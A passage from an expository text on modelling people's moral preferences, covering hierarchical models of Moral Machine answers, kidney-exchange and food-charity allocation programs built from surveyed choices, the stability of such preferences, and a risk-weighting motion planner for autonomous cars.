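The left side is the number of children the model predicts Dana would save with weight w, minus the two she did save. The right side is the group average minus w, divided by the group's variance. The two sides are equal at w = −0.34, so the model predicts that Dana will save the child 42 percent of the time. If she had answered 80 dilemmas and saved the child in 20, the estimate would be −0.97, and the group would have little effect on it.

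The pull also depends on how alike the members are. This table shows the predicted chance that people with different answers would save the child, using the most probable weight in each case.

| Children saved out of 8 | Own answers alone | Varied group (standard deviation 1) | Uniform group (standard deviation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| 6 | 75% | 74% | 74% |
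| 8 | 100% | 88% | 80% |

The first and last rows show an advantage over fitting each person separately. A separate fit to eight identical answers would give an unlimited weight and complete certainty about the ninth answer.

Covariance between weights lets the model estimate a person's weight on a feature that her dilemmas didn't include. Kim and colleagues give the example of infancy and pregnancy, since a culture that values one highly probably values the other too. Suppose that none of Dana's dilemmas included anyone pregnant. The average weight on pregnancy in her group is 0.8, again with a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with the weight on youth is 0.6. Dana's weight on youth is 1.34 below average, so the model lowers her weight on pregnancy by 0.6 × 1.34, to about zero. It now gives her a 50 percent chance of saving a pregnant woman over an otherwise similar woman, compared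 with 69 percent for the average member of her group.

In practice, nobody knows the group's averages and covariances beforehand. The program infers them together with each person's weights, starting from averages centred on zero. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with 1,287 answers from 99 respondents in Denmark.

### Eight answers to learn from and five to predict

For the main test, Kim and colleagues used the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly selected respondents. They drew groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people from these respondents, fitted the model to eight answers per person, and predicted the other five. Unlike the voting system's test, this one compared predictions with real people's choices.

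They compared the model with three simpler ones. The first had one set of weights for everybody, attached to the characters. The second also had one set for everybody but attached it to the abstract features. The third learned separate weights for each person from that person's answers alone.

The hierarchical model was more accurate than the other three, and its accuracy rose consistently as the groups grew. The two shared models also improved with more people, and the one with abstract features beat the one with characters because it had fewer weights to learn. The individual model did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues reported these results in a chart, without exact accuracies. They attribute the advantage over the individual model to the group hierarchy, but the individual model also lacked covariance between features, so the test cannot separate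 the two effects.

A second analysis compared the model's certainty with how long people took to answer. It covered 22,451 judgements by 1,727 respondents in the United States, excluding answers that took more than two minutes. Kim and colleagues measured certainty as the distance between the model's predicted probability of swerving and 0.5. Respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model was less certain. Because the model did not use response times, this is independent evidence that it identifies which choices people find hard. It is weaker evidence for the model's particular weights, because any model that predicts choices well would probably show the same pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest using response times in the fitting, since a quick answer may reveal a strong preference.

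### Finding what the formula misses

A weighted sum can miss patterns no matter how many people it learns from. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, searched for such patterns in 12,478,340 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted several formulas and a neural network, then tested each on the 20% of the data they had held back. All these models pool everyone's answers and predict what people in general choose.

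| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same weight | 57.1% |
| One weight for people, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each character | 73.2% |
| The same, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The network beat the best formula by only about one percentage point, and not until it had more than 100,000 decisions. However, the formula was badly wrong about some dilemmas. When the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally, 78 percent of visitors saved the woman. The network predicted 80 percent and the formula 41 percent, because the formula's two penalties added up to more than the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Visitors seemed to follow a simpler principle of saving the human whatever the signal shows. The formula made similar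 mistakes when the two sides differed mainly in age.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore added six features, each marking a type of dilemma, such as people against animals or old against young. Accuracy rose to 77.1 percent, nearly as high as the network's, and a reader could still inspect every weight.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) extended the method, using 15.2 million decisions, and explained the reason for looking for disagreements with the network instead of with the raw data. The formula's largest error against the data came in a dilemma where 99.4 percent of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent did so. The network predicted 17 percent, so the recorded answers were probably a fluke, and changing the formula to fit them would have made it worse.

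After four rounds of additions, the formula matched the network at 76.8 percent. Some of the additions describe unattractive attitudes. For example, the rule about saving people before animals was weaker for criminals. In a new experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28 percent less often than they saved other people. Another experiment largely confirmed that participants excused children who crossed illegally on their own but were less lenient when an adult was with them.

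Agrawal and colleagues also estimated the best accuracy that any pooled model could reach. A model that always predicted the majority's choice in each dilemma would be right 80.4 percent of the time. The remaining fifth of the answers come from people who disagreed with the majority or answered carelessly. A model of individuals could predict some of these answers, but only if the people who disagree do so consistently.

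### Predicting individuals since 2025

Recent researchers have mostly asked each person for more answers. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, used the choices of 132 people who had each decided 40 times which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. A small neural network fitted to a person's first 20 choices predicted the other 20 with 82.4 percent accuracy. Language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 51 to 64 percent when given the same 20 choices, which barely improved most models' accuracy or even reduced it. Newer models may do better.

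With still more answers, simple formulas do well. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted separate models to 55 participants in two kidney studies and reached about 90 percent accuracy. An ordinary weighted sum did almost as well. These figures are not directly comparable with the 77 percent for the Moral Machine, because the dilemmas differ and some pairs of patients are much easier to choose between than others.

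The models in these studies learn about each person separately, like the benchmark that did not improve in Kim and colleagues' test. With enough answers from each person, this can work better than pooling. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected 60 kidney allocation choices per session from 404 people over three to five sessions. Neural networks trained separately for each person made fewer errors than GPT-2, a language model, trained on everybody's answers together. However, predicting the choices of someone who answers only 13 questions on a website still requires other people's answers.

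Another way to work with few answers is to ask people about the model's conclusions. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, gave 450 people 20 everyday moral dilemmas each. After each choice, some participants saw a plain-language description of the values the model had inferred and could correct it. Removing wrong inferences raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and adjusting inferences on a five-step scale raised it by 2.3. The corrections helped most when the model had few choices to learn from. However, in a parallel experiment on films, participants preferred a summary of their tastes that included their corrections even when the corrections had not improved the predictions. A person's approval of a moral profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

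Outside moral dilemmas, a little information about a person sometimes barely improves predictions of their preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined which AI responses people prefer, with a median of six conversations per person. Knowing the individual improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general added 1.11 points. Any claim to have learned someone's values therefore needs a comparison with a good model of the average person. Kim and colleagues attempted this with their two shared benchmarks.

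People do not always answer the same question the same way, which also limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of their comparisons in every session and found that participants changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. The individual networks' error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent. Some participants may have been tired and others may have reconsidered, but the two cannot be told apart from a record of choices. A model that treats every reversal as random error will miss changes of mind.

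### When the group is a country

Kim and colleagues suggest that a group could be a country, a culture or a region. In that case, two people who give identical answers can receive different weights because of where they live. Suppose Dana's twin lives in a country where the average weight on youth is 0.2 instead of 1, with the same spread. Before either answers, the model predicts that Dana will save the child 73 percent of the time and the twin 55 percent. After both have saved the child twice in eight dilemmas, the predictions fall to 42 and 35 percent. This is sensible as a prediction, but it also attributes an opinion to Dana despite some evidence that she doesn't hold it.

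Nationality may not be very informative about a person's moral values anyway. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They found the same qualitative pattern everywhere, though its strength varied between countries. *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* covers 67 countries and attributes only 4 to 12 percent of the variation in four measures of morality to the country. Its authors suspect that their method inflated the differences between individuals, and the measures were not about crashes. If crash dilemmas are similar, the hierarchical model would partly compensate by estimating a large spread within each country and pulling individuals less strongly towards the average.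 Kim and colleagues' main test doesn't show how informative nationality is, since its groups were random samples of the website's visitors.

### People who differ from their group

The built-in remedy works only if the group resembles a bell curve. Suppose half its members give youth a weight of 2 and the other half give it 0 because they think age should not count. The average and standard deviation are both 1, as in Dana's group, but nobody holds the average view. If someone from the second half saves the child in four of eight dilemmas, the model predicts that they will save the child 58 percent of the time instead of 50. A model with two bell curves could represent both camps if its designer suspected they existed.

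How much this matters depends on how the inferred values are used. A system that averages everyone's weights would lose little, because the model lowers weights above the average and raises those below it. It might even gain, since the model also reduces the very large weights that a few consistent answers can produce. But a car that acted on its owner's values would make the largest errors for owners with unusual values, unless it asked them many more questions.

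### Features that the researchers choose

Surveying more people cannot make up for a feature missing from the model. Kim and colleagues chose their 18 features by hand and added up their effects, so their model could make the same mistake about the pregnant woman and the cat for every person in every group. They mention learning the features from data as a future extension. Wojtowicz and colleagues did something similar by having a language model write reasons for each option in a set of dilemmas and condense them into ten dimensions, such as privacy and social harmony. These dimensions predicted choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random ones. The language model's biases may have influenced the list, and the researchers did not check it against an independent one.

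A weighted sum of the right features can still misdescribe how a person decides. One participant in Cousins and colleagues' data cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependants but very little about how many, and considered the years of life gained only for patients with none. A formula that allowed such thresholds and conditions predicted this person's choices only slightly better than a weighted sum, with 78 percent accuracy against 76, but the weighted sum would have misdescribed their reasoning.

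Some people do not have a settled set of weights for a model to infer. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining why it did. Others wanted information about the patients that the comparison left out, and said it might change their answer. The Moral Machine does not let visitors ask for more information, so those who need it have to click on one of the two pictures anyway, and the model treats the click as evidence of their values.

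## Ranking kidney patients and food donations by learned preferences

Crash dilemmas are rare, but kidney exchanges and food charities routinely choose who gets a kidney or a food donation and who doesn't. Researchers have fitted preference models to people's choices in both settings. They have also asked the same people the same questions again to see whether their answers are stable enough to learn from.

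### How a kidney exchange finds its matches

Many people who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets these patient-donor pairs trade in a loop. Each donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and the last donor gives to the first patient. Exchanges usually limit loops to two, three or four pairs because all the operations have to happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A donor with no patient of their own can also start a chain of donations.

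A computer searches for the best set of loops and chains because there are too many combinations for a person to check. Most exchanges also give each possible transplant a weight, which a committee often sets ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried learning the weights from the public instead.

The adapted program uses the weights only to break ties. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can trade with either of the others, so two patients get kidneys and one type B patient has to wait. An ordinary program picks whichever plan its search happens to find. The adapted program first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, then searches the plans that reach that number for the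 one whose patients have the highest total weight. It therefore always prefers a plan that helps three patients to one that helps two, regardless of the patients' weights.

### Eight patients, compared 8,092 times

To choose the features, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, what a kidney policy morally ought to consider. Age came up 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and dependants 18 times. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers kept the top three and gave each two values, which made eight patient profiles.

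Another 289 workers then chose between all 28 possible pairs of profiles. The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and gave each profile i a weight w_i, so that:

P(i preferred to j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

This is the formula from the bicycle example, with w in place of e^U. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the top profile gets a weight of 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
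|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
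| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The model predicts, for example, that 1 / (1 + 0.236), or 81 percent, of people would choose the first patient over the second. Because each profile has its own weight, heavy drinking can count for more at one age than at the other. Separate weights only work with a handful of profiles. A survey with five features and several values for each describes thousands of possible patients, so designers go back to adding up weights for individual features.

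### Nobody said that one patient was worth nine

If 90 percent of people choose one patient over another, the formula gives the first patient nine times the weight of the second (0.9 / 0.1). No respondent said that one of these patients was worth nine of the other. As with the weights in the voting system for cars, the ratio reflects how respondents split and doesn't measure how strongly anyone felt.

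Treating the weights as the value of a life would produce an appalling policy. The seven lower weights add up to 0.483, so a program that maximised total weight would save one healthy 30-year-old who seldom drank and let fourteen other patients go without, two of each remaining profile. Freedman and colleagues deny that the top patient is more than four times as important as the second, and they use the weights only to break ties because nobody in the survey compared different numbers of patients.

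The sizes of the weights can still matter in a tie. If one plan helps the top and bottom patients in the table and another helps the second and third, the first plan wins by 1.003 to 0.339. With evenly spaced weights in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on down to 0.993), the second plan wins by 1.997 to 1.993. But when Freedman and colleagues used the evenly spaced weights in their simulated exchange, each profile received kidneys about as often as before. Most ties are probably choices between one patient and another, where only the order of the weights matters.

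Using an order also has a drawback, because it treats a narrow majority the same as a large one. According to the fitted weights, about 66 percent of people would choose the 70-year-old with no other health problems who seldom drank over the 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. But the program would choose the older patient every time the two were tied.

### Who loses when the program breaks ties

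To measure the effect of using the priorities to break ties, Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the priorities and 20 times without. Pairs joined and left the pool each day. The simulation made half of all matches fail, because real matches often fail over late medical problems or a surgeon's refusal.

Both versions matched about 62 percent of pairs. Without priorities, every profile had roughly that chance of a match, but the version with priorities matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

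Almost all of the change was in pairs where the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. These pairs are hard to match because type O patients can only take type O kidneys and only type AB patients can take type AB kidneys. Other pairs were matched at about the same high rate as before. Two elderly heavy drinkers with the same priority weight could therefore have very different chances of a match depending on their blood type, which the survey's profiles did not mention.

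Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this outcome is desirable. They call the work a proof of concept and want doctors, patients, donors and policymakers involved before any exchange uses such weights. They also say respondents should have been able to get expert advice, for instance on the prognosis of someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Letting a food charity's own people vote

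412 Food Rescue is a charity whose volunteers drive donated food to places such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff used to choose the recipient of each donation by their own reading of the charity's mission. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had the people involved build a program to recommend recipients. Their team, which included Noothigattu and Procaccia, who had worked on the voting system for cars, fitted the same type of formula to each person separately.

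The voters were staff, food donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. In a first session, each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. Up to eight features described the options, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 questions to improve their models. On 50 new comparisons, the models of 14 participants correctly predicted 83 percent of answers on average. Half of the models predicted 90 percent or more, but one predicted only 56 percent, slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

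For each donation, all 23 models rank the eligible organisations and a Borda count combines the rankings. This takes about five seconds, which is too slow for a car about to crash but fast enough for a charity, so the designers did not need to average the voters' weights in advance. Nearly all participants thought that staff should have the most influence, and the designers used the average of their proposals, which gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the decision. One staff member liked this arrangement because a computer would never have details such as who at a particular place loves peaches and bakes peach pies.

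Lee and colleagues then ran the program on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. The dispatchers had sent about 5 percent of these to the less-favoured half of the organisations, while the program gave that half about 20 percent. Inequality fell from 68 to 42 on the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 100 means one organisation gets everything. The food also went to poorer areas (a median poverty rate of 21.6 percent, up from 18.3), and the median trip shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

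Almost any program would have produced some of this improvement, because dispatchers tended to remember the organisations they had served recently, while a program checks every eligible organisation each time. Picking recipients at random lowered the Gini index even further, to 32. The shift towards poorer areas is clearer evidence of the learned preferences, because random picks just reflect the mix of organisations on the list. The comparison also replayed old records, so organisations could not turn the food down.

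### What people made of their own models

Fifteen participants also wrote a rule by hand, giving points for each feature. The researchers drew the rule and the learned model as graphs, labelled them X and Y, and went through every case where the two disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers. Ten participants decided that the learned model represented them better. For many of them, the learned model was also more recent than the rule, so the result may partly reflect a change in their thinking. The handwritten rules predicted 78 percent of answers on average.

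Four of the five who preferred their own rule did so largely because it gave better weights to the features that mattered to them. Learned models sometimes contained patterns their owners rejected, such as giving larger organisations ever more credit. Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations, but a weighted sum can't represent this because its single weight on size can only make the score rise or fall as size increases. Lee and colleagues tried adding squared features, which captured this preference but predicted slightly worse, probably because each person had given too few answers to fit the extra weights.

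The fifth participant, who represented a recipient organisation, chose his rule over the learned model, although the rule predicted 76 percent of his answers and the model 90 percent. He did not trust his own answers and thought that policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case decisions, so a model that predicted his answers more accurately was no use to him. Tests of predictive accuracy cannot resolve this objection because they compare the model's predictions with the answers he did not trust.

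One staff member instead kept the learned model, which on reflection she found more realistic. Her own rule favoured poor areas, but her answers had favoured short trips because the questions reminded her of day-to-day operations. A volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not count. The exercise helped form the preferences it was meant to record.

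All the participants said the process made the program and the charity seem fairer, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. One donor thought the program was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, which would be hard to repeat for thousands of people. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects*, the group is looking for ways to extend the method to a broader audience.

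### Asking the same question again

Most surveys of moral preferences ask each person each question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some questions. They asked people to choose one kidney patient from each of 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of their two experiments, they recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of the 52 who gave at least 300.

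On three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time. One controversial pair compared an underweight patient who would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years with an obese patient who would gain twenty years, had no dependants and had waited three years. Participants chose the first patient 53 percent of the time and departed from their own usual answer about 14 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

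Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On that pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The number of differences between the patients does not explain much either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. The best predictor of consistency was how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, and on the controversial pairs people were more consistent when their own formula gave the two patients scores that were further apart (a correlation of 0.43).

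This complicates learning a person's values, because close calls provide the most information about where a preference switches from one patient to the other. Some people may have been indifferent and picked either patient, which would be consistent in a way, although the choice would still matter to the patients.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80 percent of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73 percent of the time. This small gap probably understates how consistent people are, because each same-person model learned from about 60 answers, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions. When the researchers simulated people who followed fixed rules perfectly, models from different sessions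 still agreed only 89 percent of the time, so about half of the disagreement within a person may come from the small amount of data.

People changed their answers to the repeated pairs at a rate similar to the one Keswani and colleagues found. Boerstler and colleagues also cite Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who found that 8 to 20 percent of people reversed their judgement of dilemmas like the trolley problem.

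Random changes of this kind mostly cancel out across many people, so the order of the eight kidney profiles would probably be the same in a second survey. But the changes affect the sizes of the weights. Each of the 289 workers saw each pair once. If 10 percent chose the less popular patient, some may have held a minority view and others may have wavered, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them. A model of one person, such as those for each of the 23 people in the food project, can't average out these changes across people.

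### Reasons that the weights leave out

Moral reasoning may often involve thresholds and conditions, which a weighted sum cannot represent. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 people in the United States, who explained their thinking as they chose between the kidney patients in each of three pairs. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise did not count a feature in proportion to its size. Some ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A few counted dependants only when the patient or the dependants were young.

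Leaving out such rules barely lowered accuracy in Cousins and colleagues' tests, but it probably matters more for unusual patients. If a formula based on patients with one or two dependants adds a point for each dependant, it will give a patient with six dependants six points, while a person who considers only whether a patient has any dependants would give one point.

People can also give a feature the same weight for different reasons. Some interviewees considered past drinking because it might predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought patients who had ignored warnings should bear some responsibility for their illness. In the survey of online workers, either view would lower the weight of a patient who had five drinks a day. If a new treatment made relapse rare, only people with the first view would have a reason to change their answers. An exchange cannot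 tell from the 8,092 recorded choices how many workers held each view.

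## Planning a car's path by a formula for fair risk

Unlike the kidney and food programs, which decide who receives something, a car in ordinary traffic mostly shifts small risks from one road user to another, as in Goodall's example of the truck and the small car. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present a motion planner that divides such risks by a formula meant to be fair to everyone on the road in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They developed it at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), following an EU expert group's advice to manage risk by shared ethical principles. Geisslinger (2024) gives the fullest description of the planner in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*.

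Engineers wrote most of the planner by hand. Only two parts learn from data: a neural network that predicts how other road users will move, and a formula fitted to crash records that estimates how badly a collision would injure them. People set the ethical weights themselves, at first by assumption and later with a survey.

### Four steps, ten times a second

The planner generates trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different speeds with different shifts to the left or right. For each trajectory, it calculates the risk to every road user it has detected and to its own car.

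Next it sorts the trajectories into four levels. The lowest level holds trajectories that the car could not physically drive, the second holds those that lead to a collision, and the third holds those that exceed a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. The remaining trajectories are valid and make up the highest level.

In the third step, the planner scores the trajectories in the highest non-empty level. For valid trajectories, the cost function adds up risk, discomfort and lost progress. If no trajectory is valid, it includes only risk.

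Finally, the car starts to follow the trajectory with the lowest cost. A tenth of a second later, the planner begins again with a new batch of trajectories.

The second step needs a limit because a cost function that trades risk against progress will accept more risk when the delay gets long enough. Geisslinger demonstrates this on a simulated country road, where the car comes up behind a slow scooter while trucks approach in the other lane. Without a limit, the car pulls out because the penalty for driving so far below its target speed outweighs the added risk. With a limit of one in ten million, every overtaking trajectory is invalid, so the car stays behind the scooter without a specific rule about overtaking. The planner must also look far enough ahead, because with a horizon of one second instead of two, the car can get into a dangerous position before the planner detects the risk.

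Geisslinger and colleagues leave the limit's value to public debate. They suggest the current risk from human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand much more safety from a machine.

### Estimating who might get hurt

The planner calculates the risk to each road user at every moment of a trajectory by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm to that person. It then keeps each person's highest value. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* uses a similar formula to train a driving agent through reinforcement learning.

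To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts each road user's movement from up to two seconds of its past positions, the positions of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it predicts the most likely position and a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. The collision probability is the share of that distribution that falls within the space the car would occupy at that moment.

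For the harm, the TUM researchers used records from the US road safety agency's Crash Report Sampling System. They fitted a formula that predicts the probability of an injury of level 3 ("serious") or higher on the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale. It starts from how abruptly the crash changes the speed of road user A:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two parties, v_A and v_B are their speeds, and α is the angle between their directions. The square root gives the speed at which they meet, and the fraction in front gives A's share of the jolt. The harm to A is then:

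H_A = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv_A − c_area))

The crash records determine c₀, c₁ and c_area, which depends on where the vehicle is struck. The formula uses separate coefficients for people not enclosed by a vehicle, which give more harm for the same jolt.

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist riding in the same direction at 5 metres per second. The cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,590 of the 5 metres per second difference between them, or 4.7 metres per second, and the car's changes by 0.3, so the collision causes very different harm to the two parties.

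The formula reflects some moral choices. It leaves out age and sex. In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side were worse because someone always sits there, so the raw formula would have favored hitting a car on the passenger's side. Geisslinger and colleagues made the two sides equal. They also treated serious and fatal injuries alike because they did not want to decide whether death is worse than lifelong disability. A full minibus counts as one road user because the car's sensors cannot detect how many people are inside another vehicle.

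### Four principles in one cost

The risk part of the cost function combines four principles. Let n be the number of road users and R_i the risk to road user i.

- Least total risk: J_B is the average of all the risks.
- Equality: J_E is the average difference between the risks of two road users, taken over all pairs.
- Protection of the worst-off: J_M is the largest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
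- Responsibility: J_R adds up r_i × R_i, where r_i runs from 0 for someone who bears no responsibility for the danger to just under 1.

In Geisslinger's final version, the whole cost is:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

An invented example with three road users shows how the first two principles can conflict. The example's risks are far larger than those in normal traffic, and nobody is responsible for the danger.

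| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.033 |

Minimising total risk favours B, which leaves the cyclist with all the danger. Equalising risk favours A, although A is more dangerous overall. A planner that combines only these two principles picks A if equality has more than a tenth of the weight of total risk.

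Applying the worst-off principle requires the probability and the harm behind each risk. Say that in A everyone has a 4 percent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5, and in B the cyclist has a 25 percent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.2. The principle favours B because its worst harm is smaller, regardless of probability. With weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off, which Geisslinger took from the survey, the combined cost favours B if γ is 7 and A if γ is 8. Geisslinger describes γ as an empirical factor that brings the harm cost into the same range as the other costs, which contain very small probabilities, but here its value also determines whether the cyclist bears the whole risk.

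Geisslinger argues for combining the principles because each gives strange answers on its own. A planner that considered only equality would choose certain harm of the greatest possible severity to two people over a 10 percent chance of a slight injury to one of them. One that considered only total risk would accept a 50 percent chance of the greatest harm to one person to spare two people a 50 percent chance of moderate harm.

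According to a later paper's summary, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. The worst-off principle is probably an example of the first problem, because Geisslinger and colleagues took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, not for individual decisions in traffic. The second objection is less damaging, because people also weigh conflicting considerations.

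However, a weighted sum can have the same faults as the principles it combines. Suppose three people have risks of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, and the third person's risk rises to 0.02. The average risk goes up by 0.0033 and the average difference goes down by 0.0067. If both principles have the same weight, as they did in the first tests of the planner, the sum that the planner minimizes falls, although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. The survey's weights prevent this in most cases by giving total risk more than four times the weight of equality.

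### When someone breaks the rules

Under the responsibility principle, the planner gives less weight to the safety of people who caused the danger. For each road user, the software calculates the area that person can reach without breaking traffic law. A road user counts as responsible for a possible collision outside that area, such as one a cyclist could reach only by running a red light. The planner always assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility because their mass endangers others.

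Geisslinger and colleagues promise that the planner never gains by raising a responsible person's risk for its own sake. Whether this holds depends on how the formula scales the responsibility cost, which it should subtract from the total-risk cost. The July 2022 version subtracts the right term, but a misprint in the December 2022 preprint subtracts the total-risk cost from itself. Neither version divides the responsibility cost by the number of road users, although the total-risk cost is an average over them.

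Suppose one of three road users is a pedestrian crossing on red, with an r of 0.5. Her risk has a weight of w_B/3 in the average, and the undivided responsibility term subtracts w_B/2. Her net weight is therefore negative, so the car could lower the value of its cost function by endangering her. Geisslinger's dissertation warns of this danger and removes it by dividing the responsibility term by n. Her risk then has a weight of w_B/3 − w_B/6, half that of an innocent person's. The code is publicly available as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, and anyone who reuses it should check which version of the term it contains.

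Even in the corrected formula, the equality principle can still reward a rise in the lowest risk. With the survey's weights, the cost falls when the risk to the safest person in the scene rises, if that person's r is above about 0.55. That person is seldom a pedestrian but may well be a reckless driver in a heavy vehicle.

A more basic question is whether people should get less protection because they are responsible for a risk. One argument for this is fairness, since people who create a risk have a weaker claim that others should carry it. Another is deterrence, because some pedestrians may step into the road whenever they like if they know that autonomous vehicles always stop. But Geisslinger reports that the fair and selfish planners' trajectories look almost the same in any one scene, and a penalty that pedestrians cannot see is unlikely to deter them.

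Assigning responsibility correctly from inside a car is also hard. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the difference between a careless pedestrian and one who is running for their life. Another vehicle may swerve across a line to avoid something the car's sensors cannot detect, and the planner would then treat that vehicle as the offender. Because the planner ignores age, it treats a child running after a ball as being as responsible as an adult, whereas the visitors to the Moral Machine whom Agrawal and colleagues studied tended to excuse children who crossed illegally on their own.

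Geisslinger gives only a range for r and did not test the principle. He also offers a milder defence, that a car has to apply right-of-way rules to take part in traffic. That is true, but the prediction network could account for those rules without making a rule-breaker's injuries count for less.

### Nine questions that set the weights

Geisslinger ran an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to find weights for the other three principles. The survey did not mention cars. Each of its nine questions showed two people and two options, with a probability and a degree of harm for each person. Participants judged from outside, without knowing which person they might be, an idea Geisslinger also borrowed from Rawls, who called it the veil of ignorance.

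In one question, option A gives the first person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second person safe. Option B gives the first person a 70 percent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 percent chance of a harm of 1. The average risk is 0.24 in both options. The difference between the two people's risks is 0.48 in A and 0.08 in B, while the greatest harm is 0.6 in A and 1 in B. If the model describes them correctly, someone who chooses A cares more about the worst-off than about equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and a program finds the combination that conflicts least with the nine answers.

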